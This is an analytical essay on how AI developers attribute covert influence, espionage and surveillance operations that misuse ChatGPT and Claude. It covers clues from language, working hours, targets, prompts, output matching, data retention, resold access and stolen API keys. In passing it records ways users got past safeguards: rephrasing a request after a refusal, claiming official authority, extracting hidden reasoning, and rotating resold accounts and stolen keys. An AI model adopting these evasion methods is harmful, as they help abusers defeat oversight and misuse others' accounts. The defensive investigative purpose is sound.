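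Correctly identifying a user's native language may not reveal where they are. In "Trolling Stone", a covert campaign about a Russian man arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader, most of the users prompted in Russian, but OpenAI traced activity to Armenia and Uruguay, and probably to Kazakhstan and Argentina. Another user, in Pakistan, wrote in English. In a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia, workers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff.

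Operators can also get text written by native speakers without using AI. The Russian campaign in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 recruited local people to do research for a fake institute. Antoniuk reports that they apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. They wrote much of what the institute published, so an analyst who relied on its language would correctly identify the writers as local but could wrongly conclude that the people running the campaign were local too.

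### Jargon

Professional and political vocabulary is more likely to survive translation, because operators often need it for the people who will read their work. Anthropic found that GTG-14020, which produced files on religious figures, used templates for recording each target's *zhuashou*, literally a handle to grab. According to Anthropic, the United Front Work Department, a Chinese Communist Party body that co-opts or pressures groups outside the party, uses the term for exploitable leverage. The word alone is poor evidence, since Chinese managers use it for almost anything that helps to move a project along. It is much stronger evidence in files on Catholic cardinals and Tibetan Buddhists, from a user who also told Claude to adopt "China's standpoint" and to call Falun Gong an "evil cult".

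This kind of vocabulary is evidence about the intended reader at least as much as about the writer. A contractor who sells briefings to a Chinese ministry has to write "Taiwan authorities" instead of "Taiwan government", just as an official would. Investigators also need to separate the user's words from the model's. The user in GTG-14022 told Claude to act as a public opinion analyst serving the Chinese government, and a model with that instruction will produce official phrases even if the user never writes them. Terms in the user's own prompts and templates therefore deserve more weight than terms that appear only in the model's answers.

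A small change to a common phrase can be more useful than technical vocabulary for linking accounts to a group. Iranian protesters in 2022 used the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom". The users in GTG-84006, the operation linked to the exiled opposition group MEK, wrote "Woman, Resistance, Freedom" instead, which Anthropic identifies as the MEK's variant. Probably few people outside the MEK's circle would choose this variant, whereas Persian speakers of many political views use the original.

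### Working hours

Working-hours analysis starts with a histogram, a chart showing how many actions fall in each hour of the day. Investigators record the times in UTC, the world's reference time, then shift the chart forwards or backwards until it looks like a normal working day, and the size of the shift gives a time zone.

Suppose a group of accounts is active from 01:00 to 10:00 UTC, with a dip between 04:00 and 05:00. The table shows what this would mean in several time zones.

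| Time zone | Active hours | Start of dip | Some places that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTC−5 | 20:00–05:00 | 23:00 | Eastern United States in winter |
| UTC+3 | 04:00–13:00 | 07:00 | Moscow, Turkey, Iraq |
| UTC+5:30 | 06:30–15:30 | 09:30 | India, Sri Lanka |
| UTC+7 | 08:00–17:00 | 11:00 | Vietnam, Thailand, western Indonesia |
| UTC+8 | 09:00–18:00 | 12:00 | Mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines, Western Australia |
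| UTC+9 | 10:00–19:00 | 13:00 | North Korea, South Korea, Japan |

UTC+8 fits the activity best, and a dip at noon, consistent with a lunch break, makes it more convincing. Without the dip, UTC+7 and UTC+9 would fit almost as well, since many offices open at eight or ten. Mainland China and Taiwan both use UTC+8, so the dip can't distinguish between them, and their governments would have very different reasons to run the same operation.

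Days off and clock changes can sometimes distinguish places whose working hours look the same in UTC. Friday is a day of rest in Iran and an ordinary working day in Russia. Most of Europe changes its clocks twice a year, so the UTC start time of a Berlin team that always begins at nine will shift by an hour, while that of a team in Moscow or Beijing will not. National holidays are even more useful. Mainland China takes about a week off at the start of October and makes up some of the time by working on nearby weekends, while Hong Kong takes one day off. If the accounts in Silver Lining Playbook had been inactive for that whole week and then active on a Sunday, that would have been much better evidence against Hong Kong than their office hours. OpenAI does not report checking for this pattern.

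Few studies have measured how often the method is right. *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years* (Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory, 2026) tested it on 1,134 Reddit communities devoted to particular places. The best technique compared a community's hourly activity pattern with those of communities in known time zones and chose the closest match. It found the exact time zone 74% of the time, with an average error of about half an hour. A simpler rule, which assumes that activity is lowest at 4 a.m. local time, was exactly right 22% of the time, but its average error was only about an hour. Random guesses, weighted by how common each time zone was, had an average error of 4.6 hours.

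These are good results, but an error of one hour is enough to confuse China with Korea. The study also measured whole communities, where one person's unusual hours barely affect the average. A cluster of AI accounts may have only three users, so one who works at night could skew the estimate. Accounts that people use only at the office are inactive for most of the day and have no clear low point at 4 a.m., so investigators have to assume a time when the workday starts. Della Negra and colleagues mention one earlier attempt to locate dark-web forum users by their active hours, but it covered only four forums and its evaluation was limited. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for the small, secretive groups that AI developers investigate.

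In one of its failures, the study's method placed r/pyongyang, a community about North Korea's capital, on roughly the opposite side of the world. North Korea tightly restricts internet access, so people in places like the United States and Europe write the posts. The method had located the writers rather than the city they were writing about, which is what an investigator would want.

### Clocks, schedules and shared accounts

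The time-zone label that a computer attaches to a file is different evidence from the time at which somebody worked, though people often confuse them. The best-known example comes from outside AI. In 2024, developers discovered that a contributor called "Jia Tan" had hidden a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), the programmer Alejandro Colomar found that 676 of the 690 commits (saved changes) under that name were labelled UTC+8, ten UTC+3 and four UTC+2. The few exceptions looked like slips by someone who lived further west. Two days later, Colomar corrected part of this, because some of the UTC+2 labels seemed to come from another developer's commits that Jia Tan had reapplied.

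The hours also fit poorly with the UTC+8 theory. About 85% of the commits were made between 12:00 and 17:00 UTC, which is 20:00 to 01:00 in China. The programmer could have been a hobbyist in Asia who worked in the evening, or someone further west who worked in the afternoon and had changed the clock setting. The hours deserve more weight than the time zone labels because changing a clock setting takes seconds, while keeping another continent's office hours for years is hard. AI developers have an advantage here because their own servers record when each prompt arrives. Users can't edit that record, though they can still choose when to work.

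A change in an account's working hours may mean that a different person is using it. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, observed that the times of Jia Tan's malicious commits in February and March 2024 did not match the account's earlier hours. It suggested that a second person might have used the account, that the contributor might have been in a hurry, or that a team had been behind the name all along. The timestamps are consistent with all three explanations.

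AI agents make the method less reliable because they keep working while their operators sleep. The hackers in GTG-10007 had 13 agents that collected material on a schedule, and they ran searches for software flaws around the clock. A histogram of all their requests would mostly show when the agents were scheduled to run. Investigators can try to count only the messages that a person typed, but someone who gives an agent two instructions a day leaves far fewer data points than someone who chats with a model for eight hours.

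### Choice of targets

An account's choice of targets is evidence of motive. Investigators ask who would want the information the user is seeking, or want people to believe the message the user is spreading, and how many others would want the same thing.

Almost any political message helps someone powerful, and sometimes it helps too many groups to show who is behind it. In June 2026 OpenAI described accounts, probably from China, that generated posts blaming AI data centres for higher household electricity bills. Americans were already arguing about this among themselves, so the theme alone could hardly identify a foreign government. The fake news operation in Bangladesh (GTG-54006) supported an opposition party, and some of its stories also suited Indian interests. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for it, and no evidence of state involvement.

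A combination of targets is more informative than a single target. The Chinese-language phishing accounts targeted Taiwan's chip industry, which might also interest competitors, investors and ordinary thieves. But the accounts' users also targeted groups that the Chinese Communist Party is said to regard as the "five poisons": Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong, democracy activists and supporters of Taiwanese independence. A chip company has no obvious use for the emails of Tibetan exiles. The combination makes OpenAI's tentative link to Chinese intelligence reasonable, although a contractor that sells to several customers could easily have the same targets.

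The user in GTG-14020 researched Catholic cardinals across Asia, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and Falun Gong. This mix suggests a link to the Chinese state because the groups have little in common except that the same parts of the party-state deal with all of them. In GTG-14010, the user looked for people whose relatives were still in Xinjiang. Anthropic argued that only someone who could coordinate with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage. However, it had only low confidence that the user was a contractor for state security rather than an officer, because both would choose the same targets.

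Topic can also distinguish operations that otherwise look alike. Trolling Stone and the October 2026 campaign both involved Russian operators or Russian speakers, and both tried to influence opinion in Argentina. The October campaign mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation, which serves an obvious Russian state interest. Trolling Stone mostly defended one man against criminal charges and attacked *Rolling Stone*'s Argentine edition for its coverage of him, which would matter much more to his followers or lawyers than to the Russian government. OpenAI connected part of the work to a hired firm or individual in Pakistan and did not name a sponsor, but on this evidence a private customer seems more likely than a government.

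The apparent motive can also depend on whether investigators count every network the operators scanned as a target, or only those they personally broke into. The GTG-10007 operators scanned foreign government networks in several regions, which looks like espionage for a state. But Anthropic found that they carried out hands-on break-ins only against victims inside China, including a retailer and an education company.

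Ambitious political targets are weaker evidence of a state than they were when few others had the resources to attack them. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, used Claude against 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got inside at least 14. A few years ago, investigators would probably have looked for a well-funded team behind such a campaign.

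### The Korean-language cluster

All three clues appear in the Korean-language cluster from October 2025, and they are mostly consistent with one another, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the accounts to North Korea.

The users wanted help with malware and the servers that control it. They asked how to extract saved passwords from browsers, built fake versions of the pages that check whether a visitor is human, and drafted phishing emails. Many accounts were active in narrow windows of time, and each was used for a different task. One might be used to convert Chrome extensions for Safari, for example, and another to set up VPNs on Windows servers. This looks like a team that had divided up its work, though one person could keep a separate account for each project.

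OpenAI compared the activity with Trellix's *The Coordinated Embassy Hunt*, published in August 2025. Trellix had found at least 19 phishing emails, sent between March and July 2025, that mostly targeted embassies in Seoul. The attackers controlled their malware through GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Trellix attributed the campaign to Kimsuky, a group that researchers associate with North Korea, largely because of technical links. One server in Seoul had sent phishing emails, appeared in the attackers' logs, and was already known as Kimsuky infrastructure. The malware was also a variant that other researchers had tied to North Korea.

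Trellix's timing evidence was less consistent, linking 62% of the activity to UTC+8 and 35.5% to UTC+9, the time zone of both Koreas. These figures presumably come from time-zone settings, since a histogram of activity times cannot separate the two zones when 02:00 UTC is a normal working hour in both. If so, some of the UTC+9 share might reflect rented servers in Seoul. The attackers worked from Monday to Friday, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., and stopped completely for two Chinese holidays, Qingming on 4–6 April and Labour Day on 1–5 May, but did not pause as clearly for Korean holidays.

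The two holiday breaks are limited evidence that the attackers followed Chinese rather than North Korean holidays. Two of the three days at Qingming were a weekend, when these attackers did not normally work, and North Korea keeps the same festival under the name Chongmyong. The May break included three weekdays, but the first, May Day, is also a North Korean holiday. So the two breaks contain only two weekdays, 2 and 5 May, on which a Chinese office would close and a North Korean one would normally open. The attackers also appeared to work through most other North Korean holidays, which is additional evidence, but Trellix itself had low confidence in that comparison.

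Trellix considered three explanations: North Koreans working from China, Chinese hackers imitating Kimsuky, or some collaboration between the two countries. It named North Korea as the sponsor and had medium confidence that the operators were in China or culturally Chinese. The two judgements are compatible because North Korea is known to station hackers in China, so the hackers' working hours may match a country other than the one sponsoring them.

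The ChatGPT accounts fit this pattern in their hours of activity, which matched UTC+8 and UTC+9, and in their use of GitHub. Like the attackers Trellix described, their users experimented with fetching files from GitHub and handling its access tokens, though thousands of programmers do that every day. The phishing themes matched only loosely, since the ChatGPT users often wrote about cryptocurrency or posed as government agencies and financial services, while the attackers in Trellix's report mostly sent diplomatic invitations and letters.

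The clues also overlap, so together they are weaker evidence than they seem. Most Korean speakers live in UTC+9, so working hours in that zone add almost no evidence once an investigator knows the language. Hours in UTC+8 are less common among Korean speakers and would fit North Koreans posted to China, but they would also fit criminals among the more than one million ethnic Koreans who are Chinese citizens. South Korean criminals also have good reason to write phishing emails in Korean about cryptocurrency.

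Dialect might have helped identify a North Korean operator, since some spellings differ between North and South. The word for labour, for example, is *rodong* in the North and *nodong* in the South. OpenAI does not mention any such spellings, and a North Korean writing to South Korean victims would try to avoid them. OpenAI also noted that it blocks access from North Korea, but this is weak evidence against a North Korean operator, who could get around the block by working from abroad or using a VPN.

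This kind of ambiguity can remain even with better access. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* examined files taken from an operator, including command histories and a picture of the operator's desktop. The targets were in South Korea and Taiwan, and many of the tools were in Chinese. DomainTools placed the operation somewhere between North Korean attribution and the use of Chinese resources.

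## What prompts, files and outputs reveal

Operators tell an AI model a lot about their work because they get more useful results when they explain what the work is for. Someone who wants a briefing for a ministry has to say who will read it and what format they expect, and may upload last month's briefing as an example. Most investigators could get such instructions, drafts and files only from a leak or by seizing the operator's computer.

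Prompts, files and outputs can help identify an operator in four ways. Users name their employer or role, their files carry an institution's branding or follow its templates, and users write in the vocabulary of a particular bureaucracy. Text that the model generated for them also sometimes appears in public, word for word.

### Users who name their employer

In the Cambodian romance scam, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", a few users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". This is fairly credible, since a false occupation would have got them worse advice and they had nobody to impress. One user in GTG-14020, the operation that compiled files on religious figures, told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. This claim is easier to doubt, because people sometimes claim official authority to get a model to stop refusing. Anthropic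 does not describe the conversation, so outsiders can't judge whether the user was telling the truth.

The role a user gives the model is much weaker evidence than the role the user claims to have. Users in GTG-14021 and GTG-14022 told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese state. A novelist or a student could write the same prompt, and many people assign roles to models because they think it improves the answers.

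In GTG-34001, the three Iranian propaganda cases, investigators tried to confirm what users had told Claude about themselves. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, and the users had hidden their location when they signed up but named their institutions and roles in conversation. Anthropic linked each account to a different body:

- The Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), which is part of Iran's culture ministry. This user produced documents with official ICCO branding, including a nine-part plan for influence abroad and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral.
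- The Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a province in north-eastern Iran. It ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad, where the leaders operated a content factory called Manjanegh ("Catapult"). Dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reporting under personas with no visible link to those services.
- The Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization. Anthropic linked this account to a director-level official.

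Investigators then looked for support outside the conversations. Public sources corroborated the roles of the people who led the Mashhad command room. For the Bina official, Anthropic used public sources and account telemetry (technical records of account use). It also saw channels sympathetic to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, distributing the operation's content on the Iranian messaging platform Eitaa.

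The users' statements and the branded footers in their documents are not independent evidence, because both came through the users. Someone pretending to work for ICCO could have supplied them. Claude could also have written a footer if a user asked for a document in the ministry's style, and Anthropic does not specify whether the footers were in uploaded files or in Claude's drafts. The public sources are independent of the users, but they mainly show that certain people hold certain jobs, which an impostor could have looked up. The telemetry would be harder to fake, but Anthropic mentions it only for Bina and does not describe it.

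Even so, a hoax seems unlikely. The users produced operating manuals, target databases and content in six languages, which is a lot of work to deceive an AI company that might never read it. They also tried to hide from the company that they were in Iran.

Investigators also have to separate who a user is from who the user is pretending to be. The Bina user repeatedly wrote in the voice of an IRGC spokesperson, so someone who read only the drafts might have concluded that the user belonged to the IRGC. During the 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States, the same user attributed false claims to American research institutions such as Brookings and RAND.

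Even when an account belongs to a real employee, the work done on it may not represent the employer. An ambitious official could draft a nine-part plan that no minister reads. Anthropic partly allows for this by describing each user as working "within or on behalf of" an institution. The posts on Eitaa suggest that at least some of the work went beyond drafts. Anthropic was also cautious about GTG-84006, the operation linked to the exiled opposition group MEK. The operation's users referred to a committee that approved content, and often wrote "per our contract". Anthropic thought the users were probably assigned work centrally, but could not verify how much central control there was.

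### Templates, manuals and access

Templates are somewhat better evidence than bureaucratic vocabulary, which anyone can learn by reading enough official documents. In GTG-14020, one operator ran four streams of work and had Claude fill in "personnel research drafts", investigative "clue reports" and daily "situational awareness" digests. For every target, the templates included points of leverage, as well as scandals and activities related to China. A freelancer could invent such forms, but a daily report in a fixed format suggests a regular reader who expects that format.

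GTG-14021 consisted of three linked accounts that Anthropic associated with a municipal cyber police unit, a local state security bureau and someone at a police academy. The user linked to the bureau wrote a manual for using AI in the daily workflow, including a prompt for colleagues to copy. A manual is better evidence of institutional use than any single prompt, because people rarely write manuals for work that only they do.

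The cyber police account provides even stronger evidence. Its user had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, query a government surveillance database and distribute daily reports to supervisors. A user can falsely claim to be a police officer, but searching a police system requires real access. Similarly, one of the Iranian surveillance units in GTG-34007 gave Claude the source code of Arman, the case-management system both units fed data into. Outsiders can still buy or steal such access.

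The police academy account is harder to interpret. Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", a term for suppressing unrest and dissent, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included intercepting petitioners and closely monitoring people's movements. Anthropic calls this person a police academy student in one passage and a police academic in another. Either might have requested the guidance for a class, and Anthropic does not report that any police force acted on it.

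Pasted documents can also mislead investigators about who a user is. A journalist who uploads a leaked police file for translation would look, from the file alone, like an official with access to police files. The user's next requests usually help to distinguish the two. A journalist is likely to ask what the document means, while an official is more likely to add this week's figures and ask for better wording before sending it to a superior.

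### The "cyber special operations" reports

In a case that OpenAI published in February 2026, much of the evidence came from periodic status reports that a user had asked ChatGPT to edit. OpenAI associated the user with Chinese law enforcement. The reports described what the user called "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against foreign politicians and critics of the Chinese Communist Party.

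In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan had six themes, including accusations of far-right leanings, complaints about American tariffs and positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia. Takaichi had criticised human rights abuses there. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which the operators had apparently run without ChatGPT. The report covered five of the six themes and didn't mention Inner Mongolia.

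OpenAI then searched the internet for the activities that the user had described.

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The operation had launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont" against Takaichi | A few posts with the hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, and a YouTube channel created on 27 October | One person or a small group made all the posts |
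| Teams had built a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website with personal information about more than 20 dissidents | A site called revealscum, with those exact words as its logo | The user had simply seen the site |
| Operators had spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian was dead | Voice of America coverage of fake obituaries and gravestones, and an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that posted an obituary in August 2023 | The user had read the coverage |
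| Teams had created fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents | Five accounts that imitated the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 | Someone else made them |

The Takaichi match is the strongest because of its timing. The user set out the themes in mid-October, and memes about far-right connections and American tariffs appeared with the hashtag later that month. Someone who had only read about the campaign could not have described it in advance. The campaign also drew little attention, and by late November none of the YouTube channel's videos about Takaichi had more than four views. The user therefore very probably took part in the campaign or knew people who did.

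The revealscum match is useful because OpenAI had connected the site in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Chinese influence operation that Meta had attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI also found an X account that connected the Takaichi campaign to older targets. The account posted five tweets with the hashtag on 19 November. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January that attacked a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders, both targets of operations the ChatGPT user had described.

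None of this confirms how large the programme was. The user claimed that 300 operators worked on it in one province and that other provinces had equivalent teams. The few posts that OpenAI found could have come from a handful of people, though the user also said that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. People who write reports for their superiors have an incentive to exaggerate. The user also recorded that fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments, which is more believable because it is unflattering.

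OpenAI said that it "cannot prove or disprove all the user's claims". Only social media companies have the records to check some of them, such as the alleged filing of thousands of false complaints against Hui Bo. Others concern offline events, such as operators posing as American immigration officials to warn a dissident. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that Chinese law enforcement was carrying out a strategy with at least hundreds of staff. Its estimate of the effort's size depends heavily on one user's reports, and it does not explain how it connected that user to law enforcement.

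The evidence about the Russian campaign in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 has the same weakness. According to NPR, the operators' updates to their superiors gave information about influence campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign content. Investigators therefore have little generated text to look for online and must rely more on what the operators told their superiors.

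### Matching outputs to published posts

When operators use a model to write their posts, investigators can search for the exact words. OpenAI did this in a case it named "Fish Food", which involved several ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar ("fisherman"), a Russian media network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel.

Users in this group mostly prompted in Russian and generated text in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of the text appeared on Rybar's own Telegram channel, website and other branded accounts. The main user also produced batches of short English comments. One prompt generated seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, none of which declared a connection to Rybar. Four comments from another batch appeared on four Telegram accounts, two of which quoted the other two, as if strangers were talking.

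Coincidence is not a realistic explanation. If one short comment in a thousand would appear somewhere online by chance (an invented figure), and the coincidences were independent, the probability that exactly six out of seven would appear is 7 × 0.001⁶, or about 7 in a billion billion. Investigators also need to check that the model generated the text before anyone published it, because users often paste existing posts into a chatbot. AI developers can check this easily because they know when their model produced each answer.

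But a match doesn't show who controls the account that posted the text. Rybar might run all six X accounts itself, supply comments to friendly or paid account owners, or circulate them in a group where anyone can copy them. OpenAI could not confirm how the comments reached the accounts, and some accounts seem to have posted material that its models had not written. One account had more than 600,000 followers and another had 827, which is at least as consistent with several owners as with one. Follower counts also seem to explain why the tweets' views ranged from 57 to more than 150,000.

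The matches on Rybar's own channels are better evidence of a link to Rybar, because normally only people Rybar trusts can post there. The main user also asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including networks of accounts to amplify messages. The same user asked it to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year. These requests suggest that the user worked on Rybar's business as well as its posts. They don't show that anyone bought the services, and OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

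In Anthropic's similar GTG-24015 case, four users wrote for Russian state media. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova. Anthropic found one of this user's texts on the Telegram channel "Sputnik Moldova 2.0", where it had about 2,000 views. It also found headlines with slight variations at the state news agency RIA Novosti, but no other exact matches. Text from another user reached a live Russian broadcast at least once. These matches are good evidence that somebody passed Claude's text to the outlets, but they don't show whether that person was an employee or a freelancer. Anthropic also could not determine how much of the outlets' output involved Claude.

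Editing makes matches harder to find, but it can also leave traces. The user in "No Bell", the pro-Russian operation aimed at African news sites, sometimes asked ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, which many readers associate with AI. OpenAI found one of the user's articles on a Ghanaian site with the dashes missing and the sentences garbled where ChatGPT had put them. An independent writer would be unlikely to leave gaps in the same places.

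Failing to find matches is weak evidence that nobody used the text. Editors may have rewritten it, platforms may have deleted it, or the operators may have posted it in a private group.

### Who reads the conversations

Collecting most of this evidence requires someone at the AI company to read users' conversations, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer terms both allow. By default, Anthropic employees cannot see consumer conversations unless the user shares them as feedback, but designated members of its Trust & Safety team may read them when needed to enforce the company's usage policy. OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and outside contractors read content to investigate abuse or security incidents, among other reasons, and logs all access. Neither company's terms specify how much suspicion an investigator needs before reading an account's conversations, or how often staff read those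 of people who turn out to be innocent. This probably happens fairly regularly, since a search for a shared trace can return many unrelated accounts, and reading a few prompts is often the quickest way to rule them out.

The evidence may also be deleted before anyone investigates. When a ChatGPT user clears a conversation, OpenAI deletes it within 30 days unless it has to keep it for security or legal reasons or has already separated it from the user's identity. OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, which developers use to connect their own software to its models. It normally keeps these logs for up to 30 days, but can keep them longer when it considers this reasonably necessary to prevent harm. An investigator who receives a tip in September about an API customer's activity in July may therefore find no prompts to read.

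Some business customers have "zero data retention", under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff cannot read these customers' content even when an automated system flags it, and learn little more than the type and severity of the risk. (Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception.) That information might justify a ban, but it would not include details that could help link the account to a state, such as a ministry's footer or the name of an operator's employer.

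Anthropic can see more under its older version of zero data retention. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, automated systems that look for misuse. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it may also keep a flagged session's inputs and outputs for up to two years. If OpenAI needs to investigate a severe risk, it can withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models, and staff may then read flagged content. But it has to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so if the customer is the operator, the notice would warn them.

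Zero retention also makes it harder to notice that separate requests belong to one operation. Anthropic argued in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that its classifiers can detect state-sponsored espionage only by looking across many requests. From 9 June 2026 it therefore required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, the Mythos class, even for customers who had zero retention on other models. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use and that Anthropic backed down within three months. The rule would have made little difference to the cases in Anthropic's September report, because all but one involved only less capable models.

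Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, a compromise in which customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software searches those records for patterns across sessions and accounts and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them without Anthropic's involvement. OpenAI previewed a similar system in August.

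These arrangements could change who can attribute an attack. If hackers stole a bank's access key and used it for espionage, the bank's security team could read the hackers' prompts, while Anthropic's investigators might see none of them. The bank would have to recognise the prompts as espionage and decide whether to share them. Consumer accounts are not eligible for zero retention, so the developer can still read the conversations of operators who sign up for these accounts with a foreign phone number.

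## Resold, shared and stolen access

Even with access to every conversation in an account, investigators can't assume that the person who registered it wrote any of them. Up to three parties can be behind a request: the account holder, whose name or payment details are on the account; the sender, whose software passes the request to the AI company; and the author, who writes it. For most customers, all three are the same person or firm. When they differ, an investigator may name the wrong party or mistake two operators for one (a false merge).

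| Arrangement | Account holder | Sender | Author | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Reseller, usually under false identities | Reseller | Any of its customers | Merging unrelated customers |
| Stolen key | A legitimate customer | Thief | Thief | Naming the victim, or counting one thief as several customers |
| Silent relay | Usually a reseller | Another AI company | That company's users | Assuming that the users chose to use the model |
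| Sold transcripts | A user or reseller | A user or reseller | A user | Missing the buyer |

### Resellers

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Customers there can use proxy services, also known as transfer stations, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. A customer sends a prompt to the service, whose software forwards it through one of these accounts and returns the answer. If the AI company bans that account, the software switches to another. One network that Anthropic described in February 2026 ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and mixed requests from AI companies with those of unrelated customers.

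Suppose, using invented figures, that three customers send 60%, 30% and 10% of a reseller's requests, and the reseller's software assigns each request to an account at random. An account that handles 50 requests has a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of containing nothing from the smallest customer, so nearly every account will contain work by all three. An investigator who links the accounts through shared payment cards will find one large cluster. The accounts do belong together, but because they share a reseller. Some resellers may keep each customer on one account for a while, which would mix customers less.

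A grant application led Anthropic to an account that a reseller was using as a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. The application was for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and one customer had drafted all of it in about an hour. The account had a randomly generated email address and connected through anonymising servers in the United States. Its customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. An investigator who read only the work on the application might have attributed everything in the account to the laboratory.

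Anthropic traced the logins to proxies it had also seen in a banned account farm, a business that creates accounts in bulk. The shared proxies are decent evidence that the reseller was connected to the farm, but they are no evidence that the virus researcher was connected to the farm's other customers.

### Separating customers in one pool

Investigators who want to separate a reseller's customers have to group requests instead of accounts. A reseller can invent an email address for each account, but it normally has to pass on the customer's instructions mostly intact, or the answers will be useless.

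The content of the requests is probably the best evidence. Anthropic recognised Alibaba's traffic in a shared pool partly by a fixed prompt, as described earlier. Its February investigation also used request metadata, the technical details that accompany a prompt, to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Other metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Anthropic did not reveal what these details were. A username or project folder that a customer's software sends automatically would be much stronger evidence than a name typed into a prompt, because the customer may not know it is being sent.

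Tools and techniques can help investigators identify the customer behind resold access, but competitors copy each other. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek used the same trick to recover reasoning that Claude normally hides, so an investigator who grouped requests by technique would have merged the two. Accounts that a customer holds directly may be more useful. The Chinese dating-app studio GTG-15001 got most of its access through resellers, but its employees also held some accounts directly. Investigators could search the resellers' pools for the instructions used in those accounts, although Anthropic does not report whether it did this.

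Timing is usually weaker evidence. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign that it attributed to the Chinese company MiniMax, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours. Any company that wanted Claude's best answers would do the same. Anthropic also matched the campaign's timing to MiniMax's public product plans. That is more specific evidence, but AI companies release models so often that some dates will match by chance.

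Mistakes in this sorting also affect the published totals. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba shared some of its accounts with DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the total is correct only if Anthropic assigned each request to the right company.

Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports a much lower count from a June letter, in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Even if all of these took place after 1 May, the later total would require at least 122 million more in the eight weeks after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with an average of 640,000 in the earlier period. The increase is possible, given the peak of nearly 3 million. Anthropic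 may also have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

### Stolen keys

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so the AI company knows which customer to bill. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as that customer. According to Anthropic, the benefits for thieves include free computing, resale value, and a way to hide, since their activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner.

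GTG-50029, the lone activist who attacked European political parties, ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist wrote a program that searched public containers (software packages that developers share online) for keys left in them by accident. Another part of the system checked which keys worked and rotated among them, so that the activist's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

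In this case, an investigator could attribute both the owner's ordinary work and the activist's hacking to one customer, because they used the same key. The investigator could also mistake the activist, who used several keys, for several customers who had all started attacking political parties. An investigator who then relied on the registration details to name a culprit would name only victims.

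An AI company should often be able to tell a stolen key's owner from the thief. A business that uses Claude to answer customers' questions tends to send similar requests from the same servers every day, so instructions about breaking into a political party's website would stand out, especially if they came from a new network address. To link stolen keys to each other, the AI company needs to find something common to the thief's use of each one. GTG-50029 was building "fafsearch", a search engine for exposing people affiliated with a political movement, and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of data. If work on this program appeared under several companies' keys, by far the most likely explanation would be a single thief or team. Anthropic published the network addresses the activist connected from, but does not explain how it linked the keys.

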